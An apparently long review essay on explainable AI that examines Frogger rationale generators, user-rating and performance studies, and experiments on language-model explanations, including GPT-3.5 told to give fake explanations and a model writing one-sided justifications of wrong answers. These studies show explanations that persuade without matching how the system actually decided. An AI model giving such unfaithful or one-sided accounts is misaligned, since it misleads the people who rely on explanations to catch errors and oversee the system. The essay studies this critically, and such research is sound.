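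Blüml and colleagues conclude that such agents choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. The Pong result supports this because it shows which cue the agents relied on. The Freeway scores are weaker evidence, because a network might respond sensibly to cars in normal traffic and fail only because stopped traffic is unlike anything in its training. Either way, the reason a human would give no longer predicts what the agent does once the game changes.

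The Q-learning agent in the 2019 paper is *tabular*, meaning it stores a separate row of values for each state. In a state it has never visited, the row still contains its initial values, so the agent's move there is arbitrary. Q-learning agents also usually make some random moves during training to explore. The generator produces a fluent reason for both kinds of move.

Rationales learned from players are also weak at explaining an agent's mistakes. A player who steps under a car may have misjudged its speed, while an agent may do so because of a badly estimated Q-value or a reward like agent B's. One aim of the 2017 paper is for explanations to help people understand why an agent failed, so that they can retrain it or report a bug. To do that, people need to know what error the agent made, but a rationale learned from players can only describe the kinds of error that players talk about.

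### What would break the independence

Adding the Q-values to the generator's input might change very little on its own, because training would still reward the network for reproducing players' sentences. The players never encountered the agent. Once the board and the move are known, the agent's Q-values therefore add nothing that helps predict those sentences, and the network would do best to ignore them.

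The training target also has to change. For the step up on the clear road, it would need one sentence for agent A and another for agent B, such as "I step up whatever is in the lane". Someone first has to find out what each agent's move depended on. Systems trained on measured causes take this approach.

A longer record of the agent's play would also help. After agent B had walked into a few cars, a generator that saw this history could learn to stop describing it as cautious. But a longer record would not help tell the 82 taxi networks apart, because their records on the original task are indistinguishable.

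Some recent systems do make the explanation depend on a model's internal state. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) examines a method with two parts, both adapted from the language model under study. One turns the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, into a short English text. The other estimates the activations from that text alone, and training rewards the first part when the estimate is close. Šekrst and Geld object that a text can identify an internal state while describing it wrongly. In Frogger, for example, "the path was clear" might stand for agent A's Q-values and "the road was quiet" for agent B's. Someone who knew which sentence stood for which Q-values could recover both sets, but the second sentence would still misstate why agent B moved.

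The method's developers checked reconstructions and also tested whether editing the text could change a model's output. In one case the text indicated that a model planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed the word to "mouse", converted both versions back into activations, and used the difference between them to alter the model's state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This is better evidence than a reconstruction that the text described a cause of the model's choice, because it comes from changing the model's state and observing the result.

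## Rating studies: which explanations people prefer, and why

The Frogger papers also report one study from 2017 and two from 2019 on what people thought of the rationales. Most people liked them, but how much that shows depends on the alternatives participants had and on who had made the moves.

### Three robots and a supply of food

For the 2017 study, Ehsan and colleagues recruited 53 adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. The participants had to imagine that they could not leave a protective dome and depended on robots to bring them the food they needed to survive. The robots' route was a redrawn Frogger board, with boulders among the obstacles. Each participant watched three videos in which the robots succeeded and three in which they failed.

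The three robots made the same moves and differed only in their remarks. The *rationalizing robot* used sentences from the rationale generator, such as one about having to "wait patiently for a break" among the boulders. The *action-declaring robot* announced its move without giving a reason, as in "I will move right". The *numerical robot* gave only the agent's utility values. Participants, who knew the robots only as A, B and C, ranked them by how satisfied they were with the remarks and explained the ranking in their own words.

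The rationalizing robot received the most first places, the action-declaring robot the most second places and the numerical robot the most third places. Ehsan and colleagues used a Friedman test, which checks whether a group of people rank things more consistently than they would by chance. When *N* people rank three things without ties, the test statistic is

χ² = *N* × [(*r*_A − 2)² + (*r*_B − 2)² + (*r*_C − 2)²]

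where each *r* is a robot's average rank. If people had no shared preference, every average would be close to 2 and the statistic would be small. If all 53 had given the same ranking, the averages would be 1, 2 and 3 and the statistic would be 106. The result was 45.481, or about 43% of the maximum, with a probability below 0.001 of arising by chance. People clearly leaned the same way, but they were far from unanimous.

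The differences between the robots were significant in every pairwise comparison (p = 0.0059 for the rationalizing robot against the action-declaring one, and p < 0.001 for either of them against the numerical robot). Because the same people ranked all three, a smaller p-value here means a wider gap in average rank, so the action-declaring robot's lead over the numerical robot was wider than the rationalizing robot's lead over the action-declaring one. Stating the move in plain English, without giving a reason, was enough to achieve more than half of the rationalizing robot's lead over the numerical robot.

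The three robots differed in several ways at once, and the combination that matters most for causal accuracy was missing:

| Remark | In words | Gives a reason | Taken from the agent's own values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Yes | Yes | No |
| Announcement | Yes | No | No |
| Numbers | No | No | Yes |
| Readable true account (not tested) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the numerical robot's remarks came from the agent's decision process, and they were the only ones most people could not read. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) used the same three kinds of robot and printed one of these remarks. It is five long numbers labelled 0 to 4, with nothing to show that they are Q-values or which action each belongs to. Option 4 has the highest value, about 2.07, and was presumably standing still, since that is what the robot did.

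A readable version of the same information would be "Standing still scored highest of my five options." A fuller version might add that moving forward from this spot had usually ended under a boulder. That addition would require information beyond the Q-values, such as the training history or experiments on the agent. The 2017 study shows that people prefer a rationale to a list of unlabelled numbers and, by a smaller margin, to a bare announcement. It cannot show that they prefer a rationale to an equally readable true account, because participants saw neither of the versions above.

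Participants most often said they preferred the rationalizing robot because it explained itself. One wrote that its remarks let them "get into" its mind, although all three robots made decisions in the same way. Others liked its personality. One wrote, "He felt like a friend rather than a robot", and another called it "fun and entertaining". A few people preferred the action-declaring robot because the rationalizing robot "talks too much". No participant quoted in the paper raised the possibility that the explanations might be untrue.

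### Ratings of moves that no agent made

In 2019, Ehsan and colleagues dropped the numerical robot and compared rationales with one another. In the first of their two studies, 128 people watched five short videos, each showing one Frogger move with three rationales. The *candidate* rationale came from the generator. The *random* rationale was a randomly chosen sentence from the recordings of human players. The *exemplary* rationale was the one from those recordings that three researchers had agreed was best for the move. Half the participants saw candidates generated from the focused view, which covers the squares around the frog, and half saw candidates from the complete view of the board.

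Participants rated their agreement with four statements about each rationale on a five-point scale: it made them confident in the character's ability, it looked like the work of a human, it adequately justified the action, and it helped them "understand why the agent behaved as it did". Each person gave 60 ratings, for a total of 7,680.

The last statement is odd, because human players had made all five moves. There was no agent's reasoning for a rationale to match, and participants who strongly agreed with the statement were reporting that they understood something about a program that did not exist. The players presumably had reasons for their moves, but the researchers picked the exemplary rationales for their quality. The paper doesn't say that these rationales came from the people who had made the moves, so even the human explanations may not have given the true reasons.

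People rated the candidate rationales well above the random ones on all four scales. The statistical model estimated the difference at 1.90, a large gap on a five-point scale. They rated the exemplary rationales higher still. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that random rationales are a low bar, and say that beating them shows the generated ones are not nonsense. The random rationales were human speech about other moments in the game, so they could mention things that were not in the video. Since they were as human in origin as the exemplary ones, their low scores must come largely from not matching what was on the screen. The candidates' higher scores therefore suggest that the generator had learned to describe the current board, which the 2017 accuracy test also found.

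The researchers were surprised that the complete-view rationales scored closer to the exemplary ones than the focused-view rationales did. The gap was smaller partly because people gave the *exemplary* rationales lower marks when a complete-view rationale was next to them, even though the exemplary sentences were the same in both groups. Ehsan and colleagues think people rated the three rationales relative to each other, since all three appeared at once. If so, a score of four in this study means "good compared with the other two" and doesn't measure how convincing the rationale would be by itself.

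### Why people chose the view of the whole board

The second 2019 study compared the two views directly. Sixty-five people who had not taken part in the first study watched the same moves, each with a focused-view and a complete-view rationale. They then said which style gave them more confidence in the agent, and which they would want from a companion robot that had made a mistake or done something unexpected.

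Participants preferred the complete view by 48 to 15 for confidence, 46 to 17 for failures and 45 to 18 for unexpected behaviour. Each pair adds up to 63, and the paper does not account for the other two participants. All three margins are far larger than chance would produce. However, the failures and unexpected behaviour were hypothetical, and no participant had a companion robot or had to make a decision based on its explanation.

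Ehsan and colleagues sorted the comments from both studies into five themes. A rationale has *strategic detail* if it gives evidence of foresight and planning, and *awareness* if it shows a grasp of the game's rules and dangers. It has *relatability* if it puts things as the reader would, *contextual accuracy* if it describes the relevant events correctly, and *intelligibility* if it is coherent and mostly free of errors.

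Strategic detail was the main reason participants preferred the complete-view rationales. One participant had more confidence in the agent that gave them "because it thinks about future steps", and said the agent with the focused-view rationales "thinks more simply and is prone to mistakes". Both agents made identical moves, and neither planned further ahead than the other, so the participant had inferred a difference in competence from the wording of the rationales.

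Another participant noticed that the complete-view rationales took in "the entire picture" and that the two versions differed mainly in the scope of events they considered. This pleased the researchers because it matched how they had built the two versions. The remark accurately describes the generators, but the participants had been asked about an agent. If an agent receives only the squares around it, the complete-view rationales, which participants preferred, would be more likely to cite things that could not have affected its move.

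Errors in the text mattered less than one might expect. One participant found the complete-view style a little harder to read, but said that "the details made up for it". When judging whether a rationale looked human, some people counted typos in its favour, while others thought that only a person could have written something without errors.

Ehsan and colleagues report that participants judged understandability by putting themselves in the agent's place. One asked, "Are these the same reasons I would [give] for this action?" Others said that a good rationale "mirrored" their own thoughts. Rationales scored higher the more closely they matched the participant's own reasons. This is a sensible way to judge another person, who has roughly the same senses, fears and goals, but with an agent it measures how much the rationale resembles the reader's own reasons. The generator had learned from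 people playing the same game, so its rationales were bound to do well on that test.

Participants cared about accuracy and marked rationales down sharply for mistakes they could see. One participant had "very low confidence" in a random rationale and a focused-view one because they got the order of events wrong or referred to an object that wasn't there. Participants could check claims about the board against the video, but they could compare claims about why the move had happened only with their own idea of why *they* would have made it.

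### Faith in numbers

The 2017 result might suggest that people distrust numbers. The 2024 study found something less tidy. Ehsan and Riedl had reported in 2020 that comments from the earlier studies hinted at a difference between people with and without a technical background, mainly in confidence and understandability. The 2024 study set out to measure it. Its participants were 96 students on a university AI course and 53 people from Mechanical Turk who reported no knowledge of programming or AI. (The number is the same as in 2017, but the proportion of women is 46% instead of 21%, so it does not seem to be the same group.)

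The scenario was again a stranded explorer who needs food, now with a river of lava as well as the boulders. This time a trained Q-learning agent had made the successful moves, and all three robots used the same recording. Participants ranked the robots on five questions: how understandable, intelligent and friendly each robot seemed, how confident they were in it, and how willing they would be to give it a second chance after a failure.

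With everyone pooled, the order was the same as in 2017. The odds of a higher rank were 5.5 times as great for the rationalizing robot as for the action-declaring one, and 2.66 times as great for the action-declaring robot as for the numerical one. But the two groups differed in how much they valued a reason over a plain announcement:

| Question | AI students | People without AI knowledge |
|---|---|---|
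| Confidence | Rationale preferred | No clear difference (p = 0.362) |
| Friendliness | Rationale preferred | Rationale preferred |
| Intelligence | Rationale preferred | No clear difference among all three |
| Second chance | Rationale preferred | No clear difference (p = 0.083) |
| Understandability | Rationale preferred | No clear difference (p = 0.187) |

The group's original argument for rationales was that they are accessible to people without technical training. Yet those people reliably preferred a rationale to "I will stand still" on only one of the five questions, the one about friendliness. With only 53 people, the study could have missed modest differences, and the result for second chances was not far from the usual threshold for significance. Even so, the findings suggest another reading of the 2017 study. Its participants also came from Mechanical Turk, and they answered a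 single question about satisfaction, so they may have preferred the rationalizing robot to the action-declaring one in good part because it seemed friendlier. The 2024 rationalizing robot also made jokes, such as "I'm not just winning at life, I'm biwinning!", while the action-declaring robot only announced its moves. A fair test of whether people want reasons would have to leave the jokes out or give them to every robot.

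People without AI knowledge valued the announcements because they could check that the robot was doing what it had announced, a reason the researchers had not foreseen. One wrote that nothing crazy was going on, such as the robot claiming to go right but actually going down. This check is modest, but it is more than the rationales allowed, since no one could compare those with anything inside the agent.

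The students ranked the numerical robot as more intelligent than the action-declaring one, even though they found it less understandable. They had already sat exams on reinforcement learning, and a small minority worked out that the robot always took the option with the highest number. Most of the others did not know what the numbers meant but trusted them anyway. One said that the "under-the-hood math" made the robot more trustworthy. Some people without AI knowledge reached a similar view for a different reason. One found the robot's output impossible to understand and for that reason "deemed it to be intelligent".

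Ehsan and colleagues interpret this in terms of *heuristics*, quick rules of thumb that people use in place of careful analysis. On their account, the students associate mathematics with logic, while the others associate what they cannot follow with higher intelligence. The study did not test these explanations separately from the comments that suggested them. The numbers were causally accurate, since the agent had based its choice on them, but the comments show that hardly anyone trusted them for that reason. Instead, some participants trusted the numerical robot because it looked rigorous, and others trusted the rationalizing robot because it sounded friendly.

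### Purposes and empty explanations

Even without jokes, a rationale has the advantage of giving a move's purpose, such as getting onto the next log. The 2024 paper calls this a *functional* explanation, one that appeals to goals, as opposed to a *mechanistic* one, which describes how something works. A list of Q-values is at best a mechanistic explanation, and only for someone who knows what the numbers are.

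People usually explain what others do by citing goals, and they do the same with machines. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) reports this for self-driving cars. A purpose may be a fair summary of what a car or an agent does. For example, a planner that searches for a route to a destination has something like a goal written into it. For a Q-learning agent, "to reach the log" is a reasonable shorthand if its reward depends on crossing the river and it would have moved differently had the log been elsewhere. But the explanation is just as appealing when those conditions do not hold.

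According to Ehsan and colleagues, a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues found that "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a justification but no content, can also lead people to trust an AI system. The Frogger ratings may therefore partly reflect the mere presence of a justification. That cannot explain all of the ratings, because in the first 2019 study every rationale was a player's account of a move or an imitation of one, and people still rated those that fitted the scene far above those that did not.

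### False explanations, alone and side by side

None of the robot studies compared a true explanation with a false one in the same style. The closest direct test is a language-model study, *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024), which asked 99 people to imagine they were news reporters who wanted help with a headline. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, had written headlines for short article extracts, under instructions to give different kinds of explanation.

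The model explained its choice before giving the headline in some responses and afterwards in others. For the false explanations, the researchers told it to give a "completely fake explanation" that differed from the logic it had followed. They also made a version with no explanation, adding by hand a boast that the assistant had reached its answer after "thinking deeply and considering a wide range of possibilities". This resembles a placebic explanation because it refers to reasoning without giving any.

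Each participant read two article extracts, each with eleven responses, including the original journalist's headline. They first rated the responses one at a time on whether each made sense, whether it helped them decide, and whether they agreed with the statement "I trust this assistant". They then saw small groups of responses and ranked the responses in each group by trustworthiness.

When people rated the responses singly, the kind of explanation made no significant difference to any of the three answers (for trust, p = 0.60). Average ratings were close to 4 out of 5 for everything, including the fake explanations and the boast. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) report in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that people rated unfaithful explanations as equally trustworthy as genuine ones when shown in isolation. That claim is slightly too strong, because failing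 to find a difference does not prove that there is none. But 99 people gave two trust ratings for each kind of response, so serious suspicion of the fake explanations would probably have shown in the ratings.

The results were different when people ranked the responses side by side. They placed genuine explanations above fake ones, and fake ones above the boast. These differences were highly significant. Whether a genuine explanation came before or after the headline made no clear difference in this group. When the model could also refer to earlier articles by the same journalist, people again ranked its fake explanations below its genuine ones, and they ranked explanations that followed the headline highest.

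Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may be able to identify misleading replies when they can compare them, but are poor at catching deception in a single reply. The first claim is doubtful, because participants could only judge how each explanation read, not whether it matched the model's workings. A model that has to invent a "completely fake" reason will often produce one that fits the headline badly. In the condition with earlier articles, the researchers gave the model randomly chosen, unrelated articles and told it to refer to them directly in its fake explanations. Participants later said that irrelevant information made a response less trustworthy, so they may have ranked the fake explanations lower simply because those explanations were less plausible.

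We also don't know whether the "genuine" explanations were true. The model that chose the headline wrote them, and the researchers say a key limitation is their assumption that such explanations reflect the model's real reasoning. The study therefore compares explanations the model gave when asked to explain itself with explanations it gave when asked to lie. Both may have been wrong about why the model chose the headline. A smooth but inaccurate self-explanation would have counted as genuine, and nothing in the study suggests that people would have ranked it lower than an accurate one.

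Two other features of the design complicate the ranking. Each instruction produced its own headline as well as its own explanation, so people may sometimes have been ranking the headlines. The only ranked response without an explanation included a boast about the assistant's thinking, which some participants gave as a reason for distrust. The paper concludes that adding an explanation increases trust, but the rankings didn't include a plain headline with no comment, which might have done better than the boast. Participants who discussed the lack of an explanation disagreed about whether it counted for or against a response.

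The difference between single ratings and rankings is the more solid result, and it is directly relevant to the robots. In the 2017, 2019 and 2024 studies, participants always had other explanations to compare, and the lower ratings for the exemplary rationales show how much an explanation's score can depend on the others shown with it. Sharma and colleagues point out that people outside a laboratory usually get one response at a time. They might then be about as satisfied with an announcement, or with a rationale that gives the wrong reason, as with anything else that seems to make sense, though the Frogger studies did not test this.

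The 2017 paper proposed adding more and more errors to the rationalizations to find out when confidence and rapport begin to suffer. The answer would probably depend on the kind of error. The 2019 comments suggest that people would rate a rationale lower for mentioning a boulder that isn't there, but not for citing a real one that had no effect on the robot's decision.

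## Performance tests: whether explanations help people predict, play and catch errors

When Sharma and colleagues showed people one response at a time, fake explanations got about the same ratings as genuine ones. Ratings like these cannot show whether an explanation is useful, but performance tests can if they compare people who have an explanation with people who don't. The comparison is needed because people can often do part of the task without help. For example, someone who has watched a frog wait for three cars can guess what it will do when a fourth comes.

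Most of the studies below also collected ratings, so they show whether people prefer the explanations that help them.

### Predicting an agent's next move

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explained the moves of an agent that learned to play a simplified StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. The researchers drew a graph of what affects what in the game. For example, supply depots affect the number of army units, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys, and its reward depends on destroying them. During training, a program used records of the agent's play to estimate the strength of each effect.

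The system answers "why" and "why not" questions by following an action through this graph. For example, when asked why the agent built a supply depot and not barracks, it answers that the depot was more desirable because the agent needed more depots to reach its goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings. The system produces this answer by comparing the one depot the agent had with the three it would have needed before barracks became the better choice.

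The study had 120 participants in four groups of 30. One group received these explanations and another a more detailed version. A third received explanations in an older style, which only named something the action was likely to increase, and the fourth received none. After watching five clips of the agent, participants watched eight new ones and predicted what it would do next. In four of these, the behaviour followed a pattern they had already seen explained. In the other four, the behaviour was new, but they could work it out by combining earlier explanations. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned none.

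| Explanation | Average score (out of 16) | Correct predictions (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| From the causal graph | 10.90 | 5.5 |
| From the causal graph, detailed | 10.20 | 5.1 |
| Older style | 8.97 | 4.5 |
| None | 8.53 | 4.2 |

The last column comes from a second analysis in which "I don't know" got no credit. The graph explanations beat both no explanation (p = 0.006) and the older style (p = 0.034). The paper's text swaps these two p-values, but its table must be right, because the bigger gap should have the smaller p-value. With the graph explanations, people made a little more than one extra correct prediction in eight compared with no explanation. People who asked more questions did not predict better, which is surprising if the explanations caused the improvement.

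People's ratings mostly agreed with their performance in this study. On five-point scales, they rated the graph explanations 0.74 to 1.01 points higher than the older style for completeness, detail and satisfaction. The difference in how well the explanations helped them understand was only 0.40 points and not significant, although the prediction task was meant to test understanding. There was no significant effect on trust.

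The explanations may have helped by teaching people the game rather than anything particular to this agent. The graph describes how StarCraft works, and participants rated their own experience of the game at only 2.02 out of 5 on average. Someone who learns that armies depend on supply depots can predict any sensible player better. But the graph also contains the agent's actual goals, and when Madumal and colleagues used the fitted graph to predict the agent's actions by computer, about 95% of the predictions were correct, so the graph described this agent's behaviour well. In a simulated walking task with continuous movements, the same method predicted only about 57% of actions correctly.

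### The same policy in four formats

The groups in the StarCraft study received different information, so the study can't show how much the form of an explanation matters. In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) kept the information the same and changed the form. Tambwekar had earlier worked on the Frogger rationales.

The agent was a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway. Its policy was a *decision tree*, a branching diagram of yes-or-no questions that lead to actions. The researchers presented this policy in four ways: the tree itself, text generated from a template, a simplified and indented version of that text, and a short program of if-else statements. Since all four came from the same tree, differences in the results should reflect presentation rather than causal accuracy, except for the effect of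 any details lost in the simplified text.

The 231 participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. They then watched four eight-second clips, predicted the car's next actions from a list of options and said how confident they were. Finally they answered the same questions again with the help of one of the four explanations. Their score was the change in their confidence-weighted answers:

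score = Σ (*c*_after × *δ*_after) − Σ (*c*_before × *δ*_before)

The sums run over the four questions. *δ* is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and *c* is confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Someone who went from extremely confident and wrong on every question to extremely confident and right would score 8.

The tree raised this score by an estimated 2.5 points more than the simplified text did, and the program by 1.4 points more. With the tree, people also answered about 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than with the simplified text. Yet they rated the simplified text as more useful than either the tree or the program. The usefulness scale included the statement that using the agent "will improve my performance", so people misjudged something very close to what the test measured.

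This is the clearest case of people preferring one format but performing better with another, though it is narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, participants found language explanations "significantly more usable" than the tree, but that result comes from the usefulness scale and holds only for the simplified text. The tree and both texts were all rated easier to use than the program, and the format made no significant difference to trust.

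The simplified text fared better against the tree and the program among participants with little computer-science experience than among those with more. Tambwekar and Gombolay do not make clear whether the less experienced group did better with the text than with the tree, or whether the tree's lead was only smaller. This ambiguity affects most of the sample, since only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computer-science experience.

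The study also varied the opening video, which ended with the car either reaching the finish line or crashing. The same policy produced both videos. People who saw the crash viewed the agent less favourably afterwards, but their prediction scores were no worse.

### Learning chess from an engine's reasons

An explanation might also teach people to do the task themselves. Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, tested this with Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than most people. Stockfish rates positions with a utility function, a weighted sum of more than 100 factors such as the number of legal moves and the danger to the king. The researchers' algorithm finds the factors that count most for or against a move and puts them into a sentence.

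They call these sentences rationales, following Ehsan and colleagues, but unlike the Frogger rationales, these come directly from the engine's values. The sentences are close to the readable, true account that the 2017 robot study lacked. However, the utility function has no factor for checkmate, which is a problem for teaching chess. A second version of the algorithm therefore added remarks about captures, checks and approaching checkmates, based on human chess knowledge, and gave them priority over the engine's own factors.

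Sixty people who knew the rules but were not experts played endgames against Stockfish on three consecutive days. Each day they played three games without help, three with whatever help their group received, and three more without help. Only the unaided games counted, so the study measured what people had learned and not how well they followed advice. There were four groups, of about 15 people each if the random assignment was even:

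| Help during practice | Games won, compared with no help | Quality of moves, compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| Best move highlighted | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Best move and engine's reasons | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Best move, engine's reasons and chess knowledge | Better | Better |

The group with the added chess knowledge also won significantly more than the group with highlighted moves alone, though its moves were not significantly better. Draws and unfinished games counted as half a win.

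According to the abstract, the improvement came from rationales "automatically generated from an AI's internal task model". The results don't support this, because the version that relied only on the engine's model did not significantly improve anyone's play. The two versions also did not differ significantly, so the results don't show that the added knowledge made the difference. With so few people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the engine's own reasons.

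The added remarks may also have been more accurate in some cases. Stockfish searches ahead through possible moves as well as adding up factors, and a forced checkmate found in that search can settle the choice whatever the factors are. For such a move, "this leads to checkmate" would be closer to the cause than a remark about the king's safety. The study therefore can't be read as a comparison between true reasons and helpful ones.

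Participants also rated whether they had improved. The group with the added chess knowledge gave higher ratings than the groups without rationales on all three days, in line with its results. On the first two days, the group with only the engine's reasons rated its improvement higher than the unaided group rated its own, although its play was not significantly better. These people may have improved too little for the study to detect, or the explanations may have made them feel they were progressing.

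### Catching an AI's wrong answers

Explanations can help people play a game more easily than they can help people notice an AI system's error in a problem they cannot solve themselves. Palod and colleagues studied the harder case in a 2026 experiment. They asked high-school graduates to judge answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to find the answer.

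DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out a long *reasoning trace* before it answers, had attempted the problems. Each participant saw eight of its answers, four right and four wrong, and said whether each was correct. Four of the problems were the same for everyone. On top of a base payment of $3, participants earned 25 cents for every correct judgment, so they had a reason to think about it. There were five conditions, with 25 people assigned to each:

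- the answer alone;
- the answer with the full reasoning trace;
- the answer with a summary of the trace, written by another model, GPT-4o-mini;
- the answer with a one-sided explanation of why it was correct;
- the answer with arguments on both sides, for and against its being correct.

A third model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations. It received only the question and R1's answer. Like a Frogger rationale generator, it had no information about how the other system had made its choice. Its instructions for the one-sided version were to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

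Palod and colleagues define *false trust* as the share of the answers a person accepts that are in fact wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

| Condition | Answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy of judgments | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 57.3% | 47.3% | 53.8% | 60.4% | 45.8% |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% | 74.0% | 42.0% |
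| Summary of trace | 58.5% | 43.6% | 56.2% | 66.0% | 49.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 60.4% | 75.0% | 46.0% |
| Both sides | 57.3% | 40.9% | 60.4% | 67.7% | 53.1% |

The last column, the share of wrong answers people caught, is 100% minus the published rate at which they accepted wrong answers. It can also be calculated from accuracy and "recall", the paper's term for the share of right answers accepted. Because half the answers were right, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of wrong answers caught, so the share caught is twice the accuracy minus recall. For the one-sided explanation, this gives 2 × 58.3 − 75.0, or about 42%. The same calculation gives about 47% for the answer alone, 48% for the summary, 45% for the trace and 53% for both sides. These results differ from the table by about a point at most, which is enough to reverse the order of the trace and the answer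 alone.

People missed the most wrong answers, 58%, when they saw the one-sided explanation. When they saw arguments on both sides, they still missed nearly half, about as many as they would have missed by flipping a coin.

### What the false-trust figures support

Palod and colleagues conclude in their abstract that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that they make people more likely to accept answers whether or not those answers are correct. In the introduction, they add that these explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. In their table, however, false trust was highest with the answer alone. They suggest in a footnote that people who saw only an answer knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. That is probably correct, but it means that the explanations gave people some help.

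The acceptance figures for the reasoning trace don't fit the abstract either. With the trace, people accepted many more of the right answers than with the answer alone (75.0% against 60.4%) and about the same share of the wrong ones (54.0% against 54.2%), as they should if the explanation is informative. The one-sided explanation fits the abstract better, since acceptance rose for both right and wrong answers, though much more for the right ones.

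People accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones when they saw arguments on both sides than when they saw the answer alone. The paper says no other condition did both, but its own figures show that the summary did too, though less strongly. The claim that only arguments on both sides helped people tell right from wrong therefore also goes too far.

The results section compares the conditions without significance tests, and the differences in catching errors are small for a study of this size. The published percentages fit 51 of 96 wrong answers caught with both sides and 44 of 96 with the answer alone. Those two conditions seem to have had 24 usable participants each instead of 25. If every judgment were independent, the gap of about 7 percentage points would have a standard error of about 7 points, so it could easily be chance. The gap between both sides and the one-sided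 explanation is about 11 points, or 1.6 standard errors. The increase in right answers accepted with the trace is a little over two standard errors, which would pass the usual threshold if it were the only comparison. But each person made eight judgments and many comparisons were possible, so all of these calculations overstate the strength of the evidence.

False trust also depends on how often the AI is right. If *q* is the share of its answers that are right, *r* the share of right answers a person accepts and *m* the share of wrong answers they accept, then

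false trust = (1 − *q*)*m* ÷ [(1 − *q*)*m* + *qr*]

In this study *q* was 0.5. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, false trust would have been about 9% with the answer alone and 8% with the one-sided explanation. The explanation would look slightly safer by this measure, even though people who saw it would still have missed more of the errors. For someone whose job is to find mistakes, the share of wrong answers caught is more informative than false trust.

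Participants' ratings were again a poor guide to how much an explanation revealed about the model's reasoning. After judging each answer, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached it. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the reasoning traces. The explanations from a model that had no information about R1's reasoning were therefore rated highest, and the text R1 itself had produced was rated lowest. Traces can be long and tedious, which may explain some of this, but the result closely resembles the Frogger ratings, in which people reported understanding why an agent had acted even though there was no agent.

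People who found a trace helpful accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% for those who did not. Palod and colleagues take this to mean that convincing explanations make people worse at detecting errors. But participants rated helpfulness after deciding whether the answer was right, so their decision could also have affected the rating, since someone who has just rejected an answer is unlikely to praise the reasoning behind it.

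The benefit of arguing both sides may come partly from caution. In the paper's example, R1 had solved an integral correctly. The case against its answer lists possible mistakes, such as treating an even function as odd, but identifies none that R1 had made. This gives readers a reason to hesitate but little help in deciding whether the answer is right. People who said they already knew how to solve a problem judged only 61.5% of answers correctly with both sides, against 80.0% with the answer alone. The two-sided arguments did best among people who thought they might solve the problem given time (64.0% against 47.4%). Those who could not solve it at all did slightly better with the reasoning trace. These groups are small and based on self-report.

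### Older and newer evidence on persuasion

The worry that explanations persuade without informing predates chatbots. Palod and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. Palod's group says that study examined an earlier kind of explainable AI, which gave structured explanations such as highlighted features instead of fluent text. They also cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations from language models increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while providing sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. The one-sided explanations in the exam study fit this pattern, but the reasoning traces do not clearly fit it.

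*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) reports that two 2026 studies, one by Fan and colleagues and one by Palta and colleagues, found that people are often persuaded by a language model's explanation of its own answer even when the answer is wrong. It adds, citing Fan and colleagues, that this may make people less able to detect errors. The subtitle of the Fan study refers to "adversarial explanation attacks", so the study presumably concerns explanations written to mislead. If so, it would show how bad the effect can get more than how common it is.

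Even when explanations of wrong answers persuade people, explanations can still improve their judgments overall if those for right answers persuade them more, as seems to have happened with the traces. To measure this, a study needs a group that sees no explanations and separate results for right and wrong answers.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that researchers should judge such explanations by whether they help people make better decisions and act on them. They propose treating a model's explanations as arguments for a person to weigh, which is roughly what the two-sided condition tried. But they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. These positions are hard to combine, because a two-sided argument written by another model may help people judge R1's answer even though it isn't a faithful account of how R1 reached it. Faithfulness matters most when someone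 wants to predict or correct the system, and less when they only want to know whether one answer is right.

### Whether readers can follow what caused what

A reasoning trace differs from a Frogger rationale because the model that answers the question writes the trace first and then uses it as input, so earlier sentences can affect later ones. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences affected later ones.

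They took traces that DeepSeek R1 and another model, Qwen-3, had written for 15 easy school mathematics problems. To find the real dependencies, they deleted one sentence at a time, kept the others and had the model write the next sentence again. They turned off random sampling, so only the deletion could change the output. In their notation, with *q* for the question and *M* for the model's next sentence, an earlier sentence *s*_c caused a later one *s*_t if

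*M*(*q*, all sentences before *s*_t) ≉ *M*(*q*, the same sentences without *s*_c)

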